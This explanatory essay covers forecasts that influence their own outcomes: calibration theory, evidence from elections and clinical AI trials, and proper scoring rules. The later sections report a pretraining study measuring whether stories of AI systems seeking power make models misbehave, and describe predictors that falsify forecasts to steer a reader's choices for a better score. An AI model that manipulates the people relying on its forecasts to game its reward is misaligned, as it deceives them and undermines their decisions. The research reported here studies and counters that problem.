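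A forecaster can partly repair this by randomising. Suppose that for each student she announces 59.9 per cent with probability one third and 60 per cent with probability two thirds. A third of the students then get tutors, and the share who graduate is 0.8/3 + 2 × 0.5/3 = 0.6. A reader who rounds to whole numbers sees a forecast of 60 per cent for every student, which matches the share who graduate. Von Neumann and Morgenstern used randomisation in a similar way in their 1944 book on game theory, where Holmes and Moriarty each choose a station at random with fixed odds.

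The repair depends on readers not distinguishing between forecasts of 59.9 and 60 per cent. Of the students forecast at 59.9 per cent, 80 per cent graduate, while only half of those forecast at 60 per cent do. The repair works because the school's rule treats the two forecasts differently, so the forecaster is in effect assigning tutors by lottery.

### Calibration and its limits

The students' forecasts are right on average even though none of them is a fixed point. The usual standard for this is calibration. A forecaster is calibrated if the events to which she gives probability v happen a fraction v of the time. For example, it rains on 70 per cent of the days for which she gives a 70 per cent chance of rain. A stronger version, multicalibration, requires calibration within each of many groups, such as each school in a district.

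A forecaster can be calibrated without being informative. In a town where it rains on 40 per cent of days, someone who says "40 per cent" every morning is calibrated, but nobody can use her forecasts to decide which days to carry an umbrella.

Perdomo proves that a forecaster can efficiently find calibrated predictions no matter how her forecasts affect the outcomes. The proof does not assume that f is smooth or even continuous. It requires only that outcomes stay within a fixed range and that the forecasts don't change the facts about each person that they are based on. The remaining error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of forecasts released and checked, so halving the error takes four times as many forecasts. This is also the best possible rate for ordinary prediction, where forecasts don't affect outcomes.

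The method treats the world as an opponent who sees each forecast before choosing the outcome. Any reaction function is a milder case of this opponent. Mathematicians have known since the late 1990s how to keep forecasts calibrated against such an opponent, and K29 is one procedure for doing so.

1. For each possible forecast in the present case, it adds up the past errors (outcome minus forecast), with more weight on similar cases and similar forecasts.
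2. If the total is zero or more even for a forecast of 1, past forecasts have been too low, if anything, and the procedure announces 1. If the total is zero or less for a forecast of 0, it announces 0.
3. Otherwise it announces a value at which the total is zero, so that the past errors around that value cancel out.

After n rounds, the finished predictor picks one of its n earlier forecasting rules at random for each new case. This provides the randomisation needed when f is discontinuous.

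This largely answers Palacio-Vera's objection, since the forecaster never needs to know f. But she does need many rounds in which people react to imperfect forecasts, and they have to react in the same way throughout. The simplest requirement is that the average forecast match the average outcome. Perdomo's formula guarantees, with 95 per cent confidence, that the error is at most about 8 percentage points after 10,000 released forecasts and 0.8 after a million. These are worst-case figures, and errors may be smaller in practice, but a forecaster of national elections or banking crises will never have so many rounds.

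When a forecaster who influences outcomes succeeds, the outcomes will behave as if they had been drawn from her stated probabilities. Perdomo points out that someone studying the record might conclude that she was simply a great predictor with no influence on the data. The newspaper would pass a calibration check whether its forecast was 10 per cent or 90 per cent.

Calibrated forecasts of this kind can also fail to explain any of the variation in outcomes. Perdomo constructs an event whose probability is p + 0.01 if the forecast p is at most 0.5, and p − 0.01 if it is higher. This function has no fixed point, but a forecaster can be calibrated by switching at random between 0.5 and a number just above it. The event then happens about half the time, and her average squared error is 0.25, the same as if she had forecast 0.5 for a fair coin toss. Had she always announced 0, the event would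 have happened only 1 per cent of the time, and her average squared error would have been 0.01.

Perdomo concludes that a good predictor in such a setting has to steer the outcome. That follows if the aim is low error, but the same function shows a drawback of that aim. Suppose the function applies separately to each of 1,000 people, and the forecaster announces 0 for half of them and 1 for the other half. The event happens to about 5 people in the first half and 495 in the second, so her forecasts explain 96 per cent of the variation. She could have chosen the halves by tossing a coin, in which case her forecasts would have determined who was affected without revealing anything that was already true of those people.

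## How much published forecasts have changed outcomes

The earlier reaction functions, such as those for the bank run, were hypothetical. To measure a real one, researchers need outcomes under at least two forecasts, preferably assigned at random so that nothing else differs systematically between the groups. If raising the forecast by 10 percentage points makes the event 5 points more likely, the slope of f is 0.5.

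Few studies vary the content of a forecast. More often, they compare releasing a forecast with withholding it, or infer its influence from what people did next. No one in the cases below selected forecasts for their effects, so the cases are evidence that forecasts influence outcomes, but not that predictors use them to steer outcomes.

### Election forecasts and turnout

Before the 2016 US presidential election, forecasters gave Hillary Clinton a 70 to 99 per cent chance of winning. She later said she didn't know how anyone could calculate how many people had thought it was "in the bag". *Projecting Confidence* (Westwood, Messing and Lelkes, 2020) tested whether such forecasts keep voters at home. In the study, 1,171 people played an election game for money.

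Each player started with $15 and joined one of two teams in each of five rounds. Before deciding whether to vote, players saw their team's projected vote share and chance of winning, both set at random. Voting cost $1, and players gained $2 if their team won and lost $2 if it didn't. Compared with a forecast of even odds, a forecast 70 per cent chance of winning lowered turnout by 3.4 percentage points, and a 90 per cent chance lowered it by 6.9 points. Turnout fell by about 0.17 points for each point by which the forecast chance differed from 50 per cent.

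This slope measures the effect of forecasts on turnout, and the slope for their effect on who wins could still be zero. The researchers found no evidence that forecasts affected the leading and trailing teams differently. Suppose that 50.2 per cent of an electorate supports candidate A, the rest support B, and 60 per cent of each side normally votes. If a forecast giving A a 90 per cent chance of winning lowers turnout on both sides by 6.9 percentage points, A still wins with the same share of the vote.

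The result can change if one side reads more forecasts than the other. Westwood and colleagues found that the audience for forecasting websites leaned left in 2016. If 20 per cent of A's supporters follow the forecasts and only 10 per cent of B's do, turnout falls by 1.4 points among A's supporters and 0.7 among B's, and B wins with 50.1 per cent of the vote. The forecast for A would then be self-defeating, although giving A a 90 per cent chance in a race this close would have been overconfident.

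Nate Silver, founder of the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight, objected that the paper's survey of 4,151 people showed that readers were underconfident. When told that a candidate had an 87 per cent chance of winning, they put the chance at 70 per cent on average. But they also expected the candidate to get 65 per cent of the vote, although a forecast of 87 per cent corresponded to a vote share of only 55 per cent. In *so what about that claim that probabilistic election forecasts depress voter turnout*, the statistician Andrew Gelman (2020) rejected Silver's criticism but said he didn't know whether forecasts could swing an election.

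In a reply to Gelman, the researcher Oleg Urminsky reported that his own studies, with 854 people in all, found no significant effect of forecasts on whether people intended to vote. A member of Westwood's team answered that it is easy to say you will vote, as 93 per cent of the people in their survey did. Urminsky also argued that probability forecasts distort people's beliefs most in lopsided races, where many people would have to stay at home to change the winner.

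Experiments in real elections have found that showing voters a close poll has little effect on turnout. For *One in a Million* (2017), Gerber, Hoffman and colleagues showed some voters in 13 US states the closest recent poll on their 2010 governor's race and others the least close. Voters who saw the close poll became more likely to expect a close race, but their beliefs about closeness had no effect on whether they voted, according to official records. In 2014 the researchers mailed similar information to about 80,000 households. The 95 per cent confidence interval excluded an increase in turnout of more than 0.8 percentage points from being mailed a close poll rather than a less close one.

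The two sets of results are compatible, because Gerber and colleagues used polls, and projected vote shares had no detectable effect in Westwood's game either. Nobody in these field experiments was told a candidate's probability of winning. But the game probably overstates the effect of forecasts, because people have many reasons to vote in a real election that they don't have in a game for $2.

More conclusive information, such as exit polls, may have a larger effect. Westwood and colleagues cite a study of French overseas territories, where turnout was 12 percentage points lower when people voted after the release of exit polls. Gerber and colleagues caution that politicians may also respond to such information, so voters' reactions may not explain the whole drop.

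One mistaken forecast also seems to have moved financial markets. On the night of the 2018 US midterm elections, FiveThirtyEight misread partial vote counts, so its live forecast briefly gave the Republicans a 60 per cent chance of keeping the House of Representatives. The odds on PredictIt, a betting market, rose above 50 per cent, and yields on US government bonds rose by 2 to 4 hundredths of a percentage point. The evidence that the forecast caused these moves is their timing, but traders could also see the partial counts and may have reacted to those directly.

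### Warnings that doctors act on

Doctors now receive AI forecasts about individual patients, and randomised trials have measured the effects. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a systematic review from 2026, describes a trial with 15,965 patients and 39 doctors. An AI read each patient's electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, and predicted the risk of death. For a randomly chosen group of patients, the doctor received the AI's report, with a warning if the risk was high.

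Within 90 days, 3.6 per cent of patients in this group had died, compared with 4.3 per cent in the control group, a difference of 7 deaths per 1,000 patients. The reduction was mainly among high-risk patients, whose rate of death at any given time was 31 per cent lower (95 per cent confidence interval 10 to 47 per cent) when their doctors received the warning.

These forecasts were usefully self-defeating. If a high-risk patient had a 20 per cent chance of dying when nobody saw the forecast, a 31 per cent lower death rate would reduce it to about 14 per cent, so a forecast of 20 per cent would be about 6 points too high once a doctor read it. The trial doesn't give a full slope, because it compared a warning with no warning and did not vary the stated risk.

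A second review, *Randomized Controlled Trials Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Care*, reports that 0.2 per cent of the high-risk patients whose doctors were warned died of heart problems, against 2.4 per cent of those in the control group, and that several of the trial's authors declared a financial interest in the system. It also covers a trial with 43,234 patients in which an AI looked for a type of heart attack on ECGs. Emergency patients had their blocked artery opened after a median of 82 minutes with the AI's alerts and 96 minutes without them.

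Other warnings have had no measurable effect on deaths. *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms* tested an AI that screens for hearts that pump too little blood with each beat. Mortality was 4.3 per cent with the AI's help and 4.5 per cent without it, a difference well within chance. Doctors ordered heart ultrasounds for about 17 per cent of patients in each group. If people who receive a forecast act much as they would have without it, the reaction function will be close to flat.

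### Harm that accuracy checks miss

In the trial of death warnings, doctors gave more attention to patients with bad forecasts. If doctors instead withhold a scarce or burdensome treatment from such patients, the forecasts can become self-fulfilling. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) shows that a model can harm patients this way while its measured accuracy improves.

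In one example, a hospital gives radiotherapy to everyone with end-stage cancer but wants to spare some patients the side effects. It builds a model to predict who will survive for six months, and treats only the patients predicted to live that long. Fast-growing tumours shorten life, so the model predicts worse survival for patients who have them. But radiotherapy works better on fast-growing tumours, so the hospital withdraws treatment from the patients it was helping most.

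Suppose there are 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 100 with fast-growing ones. After six months, 70 of the slow-growing group are alive with or without radiotherapy, while 50 of the fast-growing group are alive with it and 30 without it. The model learns from past patients, all of whom received radiotherapy, so it forecasts survival of 70 per cent for the slow-growing group and 50 per cent for the fast-growing group. The hospital then treats only patients with a forecast above 60 per cent.

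A common measure of accuracy is the AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen survivor above a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting half. It is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. Van Amsterdam and colleagues show that, with only two groups, the AUC is the average of the shares in the third and fourth rows of this table.

| | Before the hospital uses the model | After |
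|---|---|---|
| Survivors among 100 patients with slow-growing tumours | 70 | 70 |
| Survivors among 100 patients with fast-growing tumours | 50 | 30 |
| Share of all survivors who had the better forecast | 58% | 70% |
| Share of all deaths among patients with the worse forecast | 63% | 70% |
| AUC | 0.60 | 0.70 |

The model causes 20 extra deaths, and its AUC rises because those deaths are among the patients it had ranked lower. If the hospital kept whichever of several models had the highest AUC after release, it would choose this one over a model that did not change anyone's treatment, and repeating that selection would be steering.

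A calibration check would catch the problem at first, since the model forecasts 50 per cent survival for patients of whom only 30 per cent now survive. But if the hospital then retrains the model on the new data, it will correctly forecast 30 per cent, and the patients will still go without treatment. For these patients, f(p) is 0.5 when p is above the hospital's threshold of 60 per cent and 0.3 when p is below it, so 30 per cent is the only correct forecast. If the threshold were 40 per cent, a forecast of 50 per cent would also be correct.

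A model's AUC can fall because its predictions are helping patients. Suppose that, without treatment, 30 of 100 high-risk patients and 10 of 100 low-risk patients would have heart attacks. A hospital that previously treated nobody then starts giving the high-risk group a drug that halves their risk. The AUC falls from 0.66 to 0.56 because the two groups' outcomes have become more alike. If the hospital withdrew the model for poor accuracy and the treatment stopped, 15 more patients would have heart attacks.

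Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that if a model is calibrated both before and after its release, it has either left treatment unchanged or changed it only where treatment makes no difference. The proof assumes that the hospital previously treated everyone or no one and that patients fall into two groups. The paper uses theory and simulations without patient data, so it shows how the harm can happen but not how often.

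#### Coma after cardiac arrest

Doctors' forecasts may be self-fulfilling when a patient remains in a coma after cardiac arrest. If the doctors expect no recovery, they may withdraw life support, and the patient dies. *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* points out that nobody can then discover whether the forecast was wrong.

In *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025) asked 38 experts to review 1,431 patients at one US centre. The patients had died after doctors limited or withdrew life support, or from organ failure or another cardiac arrest. The researchers invited three or four experts to review each case and estimate the patient's chance of waking and leaving hospital alive if treatment had continued. At least one expert put this chance at 1 per cent or more in 64 per cent of cases, but all of them did in only 16 per cent. At least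 one put it at 10 per cent or more in 203 cases, and all of them did in 18.

Suppose a patient would have a 10 per cent chance of recovery with continued treatment. Forecasts of 10 per cent and zero are both correct if the first leads doctors to continue treatment and the second leads them to stop. The average slope of f between these two forecasts is 1. For most of Elmer's patients, the forecast could make less difference, since the median estimate was below 1 per cent. This influence is inferred from the opinions of experts who knew that the patients had died.

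Patients whose doctors continued treatment provide better evidence about recovery. *Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy* (Goetze, Rémi and colleagues, 2026) reports on 101 people in Germany who were still comatose three days after cardiac arrest and whose doctors did not withdraw life support in the first four weeks. A third had a good outcome after a year, including 5 of the 24 patients who had shown no eye reflexes in the first week, a standard sign of a poor prognosis. If doctors had stopped treatment because of that sign alone, all 24 deaths would have seemed to confirm the prognosis.

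No patient with two or more bad signs within 14 days had a good outcome, which supports the usual advice to combine tests. Goetze and colleagues found that patients taken off life support early resembled those who did badly, so most of the forecasts for these patients may have been right. But doctors and families saw the test results, and Goetze and colleagues say they cannot fully rule out self-fulfilling forecasts.

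#### Credit scores

*When Predictions Shape Reality* describes how a credit score can also be self-fulfilling. A bank charges a higher interest rate to an applicant with a high predicted risk of default, and the larger payments then cause the default. This example explains the mechanism but doesn't measure the size of the effect. A lender could measure how much the interest rate affects the chance of default by randomly offering different rates to applicants with the same score.

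Suppose a bank charges a higher interest rate to anyone whose predicted risk of default is above 12 per cent. One borrower has a 10 per cent chance of default at the ordinary rate and a 16 per cent chance at the higher one. As with the coma patients, a forecast of either 10 or 16 per cent would be correct once the bank acted on it. Kehrenberg and colleagues suggest forecasting the risk at each interest rate, so that the bank can see that charging the higher rate adds 6 percentage points.

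Philosophers have asked whether anything is wrong with such a score apart from the harm to the borrower. One answer is that the score hides the lender's mistake, because a default looks like proof that the lender was right to charge more. A failed forecast would have given people a reason to examine how the lender made it. The borrower may then find it hard to hold anyone responsible.

A forecast can also come true only in the records. If police send extra patrols to a street because a program predicts crime there, they may record more offences even if crime there has not increased.

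### Stories about AI in training data

Language models learn from text that includes much discussion of AI, a lot of it about machines that deceive people or seize power. Some researchers worry that models will learn to behave the same way, a problem they call self-fulfilling misalignment. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this by training four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model.

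The first version learned from about 550 billion tokens, or word fragments, of mostly ordinary web text. For the second, the researchers filtered out most of the text about AI, a little over 9 per cent of the main training data, and replaced it with other text. The third and fourth learned from the ordinary text plus about 1 per cent artificial documents, including fake news stories, research papers and science fiction. AI systems misbehaved in high-stakes situations in the third version's documents and behaved well in the fourth's.

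The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and asked it to choose between a good and a bad action in 4,174 scenarios, such as whether to make its successor loyal to its own goals. They had produced artificial documents about situations similar to 2,671 of the scenarios, but not the other 1,503. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action before any further training.

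| Training text | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misbehaving AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

If we treat the two sets of documents as forecasts of 100 and 0 per cent misbehaviour, the average slope of f is (51 − 9)/100 = 0.42, or 0.34 on the questions without matching documents. These estimates are rough, because the documents described AI behaviour without giving probabilities and the effect may depend on the number of documents.

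The evidence is much stronger for good behaviour than for bad. Extra documents about misbehaving AI raised the rate of misbehaviour by only 6 points, from 45 to 51 per cent, on the matching questions and not at all on the others. Guessing would give 50 per cent on a question with two choices, so these scores may partly reflect a small model answering at random. The researchers had only enough computing power to train each version once, so they couldn't measure how much the results vary by chance.

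All four models then had the same further training, on example conversations and comparisons of better and worse answers. When told to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text chose the bad action 34 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for the model trained on text about well-behaved AI. The model trained on text about misbehaving AI now chose the bad action less often than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away, although some other ways of adding the documents did leave a lasting increase in bad behaviour.

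The timing of the documents mattered less than their content. When the researchers added documents about well-behaved AI only in the last 1 per cent of the initial training, the rate after the further training was 15 per cent, compared with 13 per cent when they spread ten times as many documents throughout. The model's average score on general ability tests was 2 to 4 points lower with the added documents.

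Choosing between two written options is also much easier than behaving well over a long task. The models were far smaller than leading commercial ones, and their further training was simpler than what leading developers use. The safety examples in that training were mostly about harmful requests from users, not about AI systems seeking power. The added documents also didn't prevent "emergent misalignment", in which training a model on a narrow set of unsafe examples makes it misbehave more widely.

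Other language models wrote the artificial documents, so the experiment shows that text from existing models can change how a later model behaves. Because the researchers chose what that text would say and how much of it to include, the experiment doesn't measure how much models' writing influences later models when it reaches their training data through the open web.

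## Whether rewarding accuracy produces honest forecasts

A forecaster whose pay depends on accuracy has a reason to consider how her forecast will affect the outcome. If she knows the reaction function f exactly and cares only about her expected score, she will publish the forecast p that maximises that score, S(p, f(p)). This forecast is known in the literature as performatively optimal.

A forecast p* is performatively stable if the expert would not want to revise it once its effects had occurred, because no other report would score better against the resulting probability, f(p*). Under a strictly proper scoring rule, this holds exactly when p* = f(p*), so the stable forecasts are the fixed points of f. Oesterheld and colleagues treat fixed points as the standard of honesty because the expert still believes such a forecast after publishing it.

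The score-maximising forecast scores at least as well as any stable one, but it is harder to recognise. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that a newspaper can check whether a forecast is stable using only the data that follow one release. To check that a forecast maximises the score, the newspaper would also have to know what would happen under every other forecast.

### Why the two almost never coincide

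Under the quadratic rule, the expected score is −(p − f(p))² − f(p)(1 − f(p)), which combines a penalty for inaccuracy with one for uncertainty. Setting its derivative to zero gives

2(f(p) − p) + f′(p)(2p − 1) = 0, or p − f(p) = f′(p)(p − ½).

The left side of the second equation is the error in the published forecast, which is zero at a fixed point, so the right side must be zero too. That requires either f′(p) = 0, meaning a slightly different forecast would have no effect, or a fixed point of exactly 50 per cent. At any other fixed point between 0 and 1, the expert can raise her score by moving her forecast away from it.

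At the bank-run fixed point of 0.9, the expert can improve her expected score by announcing 0.91 instead. The true probability then rises to 0.906, so she incurs an inaccuracy penalty of about 0.00001. But the event is now more certain, which lowers the uncertainty penalty from 0.090 to 0.085. She gains roughly 350 times what she loses, because the penalty for a small misreport depends on its square, while the benefit is proportional to the misreport itself.

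The earlier back-road example happens to be an exception, because its fixed point of 50 per cent is also the score-maximising forecast. If only half as many drivers respond, the fixed point is 64 per cent, but the expert maximises her expected score by announcing 61 per cent. Her lower forecast keeps some drivers away and raises the chance of a clear road to 66 per cent.

Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, studied a "drift" model in which the true probability moves some fraction of the way towards the forecast. In this model, an expert rewarded for accuracy exaggerates, forecasting too high when the probability is above 50 per cent and too low when it is below. For example, suppose an event has an 87.5 per cent chance of happening, and that chance moves a fifth of the way towards her forecast. Under the quadratic scoring rule, her best forecast is 100 per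 cent, which raises the true chance to 90 per cent.

Changing the scoring rule does not remove the problem. For any rule, let G(p) = S(p, p) be the expected score of an honest forecast p when p is the true probability. Gneiting and Raftery showed that a rule is strictly proper exactly when G is strictly convex and S(p, q) = G(p) + G′(p)(q − p), with a suitable choice of slope wherever G has a corner. Where the functions are smooth, the condition for the best score becomes

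(p − f(p)) G″(p) = f′(p) G′(p).

A fixed point can satisfy this only where f is flat or where G is at its lowest. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for every strictly proper scoring rule and every point strictly between 0 and 1, some reaction function has that point as its only fixed point but gives a different forecast a better score. Their proof starts with f(p) = p, so every forecast is a fixed point. Because G is convex, some other forecast scores higher than the chosen point. They then tilt f just enough to make the chosen point the only fixed point, which changes the scores so little that the other forecast still scores higher.

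Their second theorem shows that such cases are typical. If f is drawn at random from a sufficiently smooth and spread-out distribution, there is zero probability that a score-maximising forecast strictly between 0 and 1 is also a fixed point. The theorem does not cover forecasts of exactly 0 or 1. If forecasting a run with probability 1 made the run certain, the forecast would be correct and would earn a perfect score.

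### The bank run under two scoring rules

The newspaper's bank-run function has fixed points at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. Oesterheld and colleagues double the earlier quadratic score and add 1, so that a forecast that is both certain and correct scores 1. This doesn't change which forecast is best. At a fixed point p, the forecast is accurate and its expected score is 1 − 2p(1 − p). Both 0.1 and 0.9 therefore score 0.82, and the expert has no reason to prefer a fairly safe bank to one that will probably fail.

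She can do better than either by announcing that a run is certain, which makes the true probability 94.6 per cent. The run does not happen 5.4 per cent of the time, and her score is then 2 points lower, so her expected score is 1 − 2(0.054) = 0.892.

Under the logarithmic rule she can't announce certainty, because she would score minus infinity whenever the bank survived. Here G′(p) = log(p/(1 − p)) and G″(p) = 1/(p(1 − p)), so the condition for the best score is

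(p − f(p)) / (p(1 − p)) = f′(p) log(p/(1 − p)).

At p = 0.97 the left side is 1.16 and the right side is 1.35, so a higher forecast would score better. At p = 0.975 the left side is 1.51 and the right side is still 1.35, so the forecast is too high. The two sides are equal at about p = 0.973, where the true probability is 0.937.

| Forecast | True probability of a run | Quadratic score | Logarithmic score |
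|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.082 | 0.844 | −0.316 |
| 0.10 | 0.100 | 0.820 | −0.325 |
| 0.60 | 0.600 | 0.520 | −0.673 |
| 0.90 | 0.900 | 0.820 | −0.325 |
| 0.97 | 0.936 | 0.878 | −0.252 |
| 1.00 | 0.946 | 0.892 | −∞ |

Understating the risk also scores better than the honest forecast of 0.1, but by less than overstating it. The expert's forecast can push the chance of a run as high as 94.6 per cent, but no lower than about 8 per cent. Overstating the risk therefore scores best because it makes the outcome slightly more predictable, and neither scoring rule takes the depositors into account.

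Maximising the score can also favour the safer outcome. With the simpler function 0.05 + 0.6p, the honest forecast is 12.5 per cent, but under the quadratic rule the expert scores best by announcing that there is no risk. The true chance of a run is then 5 per cent, so depositors are better off than under the honest forecast, although the forecast they read in the newspaper is false.

### How far the forecast can be from the truth

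Oesterheld and colleagues also limit how wrong a score-maximising forecast can be. For two outcomes, their bound is

|p − f(p)| ≤ |f′(p)| × |G′(p)| / G″(p).

The slope f′ measures the forecast's influence on the event. G′ measures how much an honest forecaster's score changes with the event's probability, and so how much the expert can gain by shifting it. G″ measures how heavily the rule penalizes a small misreport. The error is therefore small if the expert has little influence, gains little by using it or is penalized heavily for misreporting.

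For the quadratic rule, G′/G″ is p − ½, so the error is at most half the slope. With a slope of 0.2, the limit is 10 percentage points. The error reaches that limit in the example above from Chan's drift model, where the expert announces 100 per cent and the truth is 90. For the logarithmic rule, the limit is about 0.22 times the slope, or 4.5 points for the same slope. The logarithmic rule does less well if errors are measured in odds. If the expert announces 1 in 1,000 when the truth is 1 in 100, the error is less than a percentage point, but the event looks ten times rarer.

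A forecast can be nearly accurate and still be far from any fixed point. If the slope of f never exceeds some number L below 1, the distance to the only fixed point is at most the error bound divided by 1 − L, which grows without limit as L approaches 1. In a version of one of the paper's examples, the only fixed point is 80 per cent, but f stays just above the diagonal at every lower forecast, and announcing 0 makes the true chance 2.4 per cent. An expert scored by the quadratic rule will announce 0. Readers who check her record will find an error of 2.4 points and may never learn that the only fully honest forecast was 80 per cent.

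### Changing the scoring rule

Since the bound depends on G′/G″, a rule could reduce the error by making that ratio small everywhere. For two outcomes, an exponential rule with G(p) proportional to e^(Kp) does this. The ratio is then 1/K for every forecast, so a large enough K makes the error arbitrarily small. With K = 100, an expert forecasting the bank run would announce about 91.5 per cent, and the true chance would be 90.9 per cent.

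The drawback is that the rule penalizes errors very unevenly. With K = 100, the penalty for the same small misreport is about 17 million times as large when the true probability is two thirds as when it is one half. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that nobody would pay a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy near two thirds and a few cents for accuracy near one half, and that an AI trained this way might forecast poorly wherever the reward for accuracy was small. They prove that every rule with a comparably tight guarantee has this defect, and that the disparity grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks.

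The exponential rule also determines which fixed point the expert chooses. As written, it rewards high probabilities of a run, so she chooses the forecast near 0.9. If its designers had applied the same formula to the probability that the bank survives, she would have chosen the one near 0.1. They therefore have to decide which outcome the rule should favour. Because G is convex, no strictly proper rule gives its best score to a fixed point that lies between others, such as 0.6.

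With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small for all reaction functions with a given maximum slope. A forecast for two outcomes can only move up or down, but with three it can also move to different probabilities that would earn the same expected score if they were true. For any proper rule, the proof constructs a reaction function under which misreporting in this way shifts the true probabilities towards a set that scores better, and the expert gains more from the shift than she loses by misreporting.

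The theorem shows that some error is unavoidable, but when influence is slight, the proof guarantees an error of only about 0.013 times the maximum slope. The evidence for larger errors comes from simulations with the quadratic rule. Oesterheld and colleagues generated 1,000 random linear reaction functions for events with five possible outcomes. They found the score-maximising forecast for 948 of them and stopped the search on the rest after two minutes each. The average distance between the forecast and the true probabilities was 0.10, about what you get by overstating one outcome by 7 percentage points and understating another by the same amount. In a quarter of cases the distance was more than 0.138.

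Errors tended to be larger when the honest forecast heavily favored one outcome, and this mattered somewhat more than the strength of the expert's influence. But random linear functions are a poor guide to how depositors or voters behave, so the averages indicate only that substantial errors can occur without a specially constructed world.

#### Penalising only the inaccuracy

Another remedy is to stop penalizing the expert for uncertainty. Chan considers a fixed salary combined with audits that are more likely to catch a forecast the further it is from the true probability. The expert then does best by telling the truth. But Chan acknowledges that this assumes auditors who in effect know the true probability, and that it is unclear how to penalize an algorithm for failing an audit.

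*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) proves a general impossibility result for ordinary scoring rules, which use only the forecast and the outcome. The paper proposes scoring each forecast by an unbiased estimate of the gap between the forecast and the probabilities it brings about.

Such an estimate can be simple when events repeat. Suppose the newspaper publishes one forecast p for two similar banks whose fates are independent, and records 1 for a run and 0 for none. The product of the two errors, (p − y₁)(p − y₂), averages (p − f(p))², with no term for uncertainty. If this product is the expert's penalty, her expected penalty is zero at any fixed point and 0.003 if she announces a certain run. She no longer gains by exaggerating, but the fixed points 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 are now tied for best. The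 method also requires a second, similar event with an independent outcome, which a presidential election doesn't have.

### Scoring predictors against each other

Rubi Hudson, who also worked on the 2023 theorems, proposes using a rival in place of a second event. In the scheme of Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, each predictor receives its own score minus the average score of its rivals. The payments always add up to zero. With two predictors and the original quadratic rule, the first receives

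[−(p₁ − q)² − q(1 − q)] − [−(p₂ − q)² − q(1 − q)] = (p₂ − q)² − (p₁ − q)²,

where q is the true probability after publication. The uncertainty term cancels. If the first predictor makes the event easier to predict, its rival's score rises by the same amount, and the gain disappears from the difference.

Suppose the newspaper publishes only the first predictor's forecast, p₁. The second predictor sees p₁, knows f and privately reports f(p₁). The first predictor then receives −(p₁ − f(p₁))², which is highest at a fixed point. As with the two banks, this arrangement removes the reward for exaggeration but gives every fixed point the same reward.

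Hudson's main results avoid the tie by asking for conditional forecasts, which say what would happen under each action the reader might take. Suppose a regulator can lend money to a troubled bank, giving it a 50 per cent chance of survival, or do nothing, which leaves it with a 25 per cent chance. She will choose whichever action has the better forecast. If a single predictor under the logarithmic rule is honest, she makes the loan and it scores −0.69 on average. If it falsely forecasts a 20 per cent chance of survival with the loan, she does nothing, and its honest forecast of 25 per cent scores −0.56 on average because that outcome is more predictable. She doesn't discover the lie because she never makes the loan. Hudson takes the probabilities in this example, but not the bank, from Othman and Sandholm, who proved in 2010 that no scoring rule treating all outcomes alike can prevent this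 with a single predictor if the reader always picks the action that looks best.

With two predictors, the regulator can believe whichever forecast is more favourable for each action. If only one predictor lies about the loan, she still makes it, and the liar scores 0.22 less than its honest rival. If both lie, either can win by 0.22 by switching to the truth, because she then makes the loan. Overstating an action's prospects also fails, because she then takes that action and an honest rival scores better. An equilibrium is a situation where neither predictor can gain by changing only its own report. In every equilibrium, the regulator takes the action she would have chosen had she known the truth, and both forecasts for that action are correct.

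Nobody has to tell the predictors which outcomes are good, because here the person who reads the forecasts makes the choice. This partly answers Rubi and Johannes's objection that choosing among self-fulfilling forecasts means specifying what is better for humanity. Hudson also proves that, among rules that treat outcomes alike, only zero-sum ones can remove the predictors' incentive to influence that choice, and infers that zero-sum incentives are unlikely to arise by accident.

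Hudson tested zero-sum scoring between rival models, using small neural networks in a setting with eight actions and eight outcomes. The training deliberately let each model raise its score by influencing the simulated user's decision. Models without a rival became very accurate about the actions the user took, but their accuracy across all actions fell after an initial rise, and the user stopped benefiting from further training. With zero-sum scoring, both accuracy and the user's benefit kept improving. Zero-sum scoring also reduced manipulation in models that had already learned it.

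The actions have to be described in enough detail. In one of the paper's examples, a professor asks for forecasts about several restaurants but not about individual dishes. A predictor can still influence what he orders, perhaps by predicting that he won't enjoy his meal, which leads him to order something cheap. Hudson shows that a reader can search even a very long list of detailed actions by repeatedly dividing it in half.

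#### Unequal knowledge and collusion

The theorems assume that all the predictors know the true probabilities. If they don't, the better-informed one gains (p₂ − q)² whenever the reader takes an action that its rival misjudges. For example, suppose the bank has a 50 per cent chance of survival with the loan and 25 per cent without it. The rival is right about the loan but believes that doing nothing gives 60 per cent. The regulator averages the two forecasts, which Hudson's theorems also allow. If the informed predictor is honest, the average forecast is 50 per cent with the loan and 42.5 without it, so she makes the loan and both predictors receive zero. If it says that the loan gives only 30 per cent, the average for the loan falls to 40. She then does nothing, which halves the bank's chance of survival, and the informed predictor gains 0.35², or about 0.12.

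Believing the more favourable forecast would not have helped, because the rival's mistake alone would then have led her to do nothing. The scheme still worked in Hudson's experiments when one model produced pairs of slightly different predictions, but those differences were much smaller than the difference made by a rival that is badly wrong about one action. Whether the scheme works in theory when predictors have different information is still an open question.

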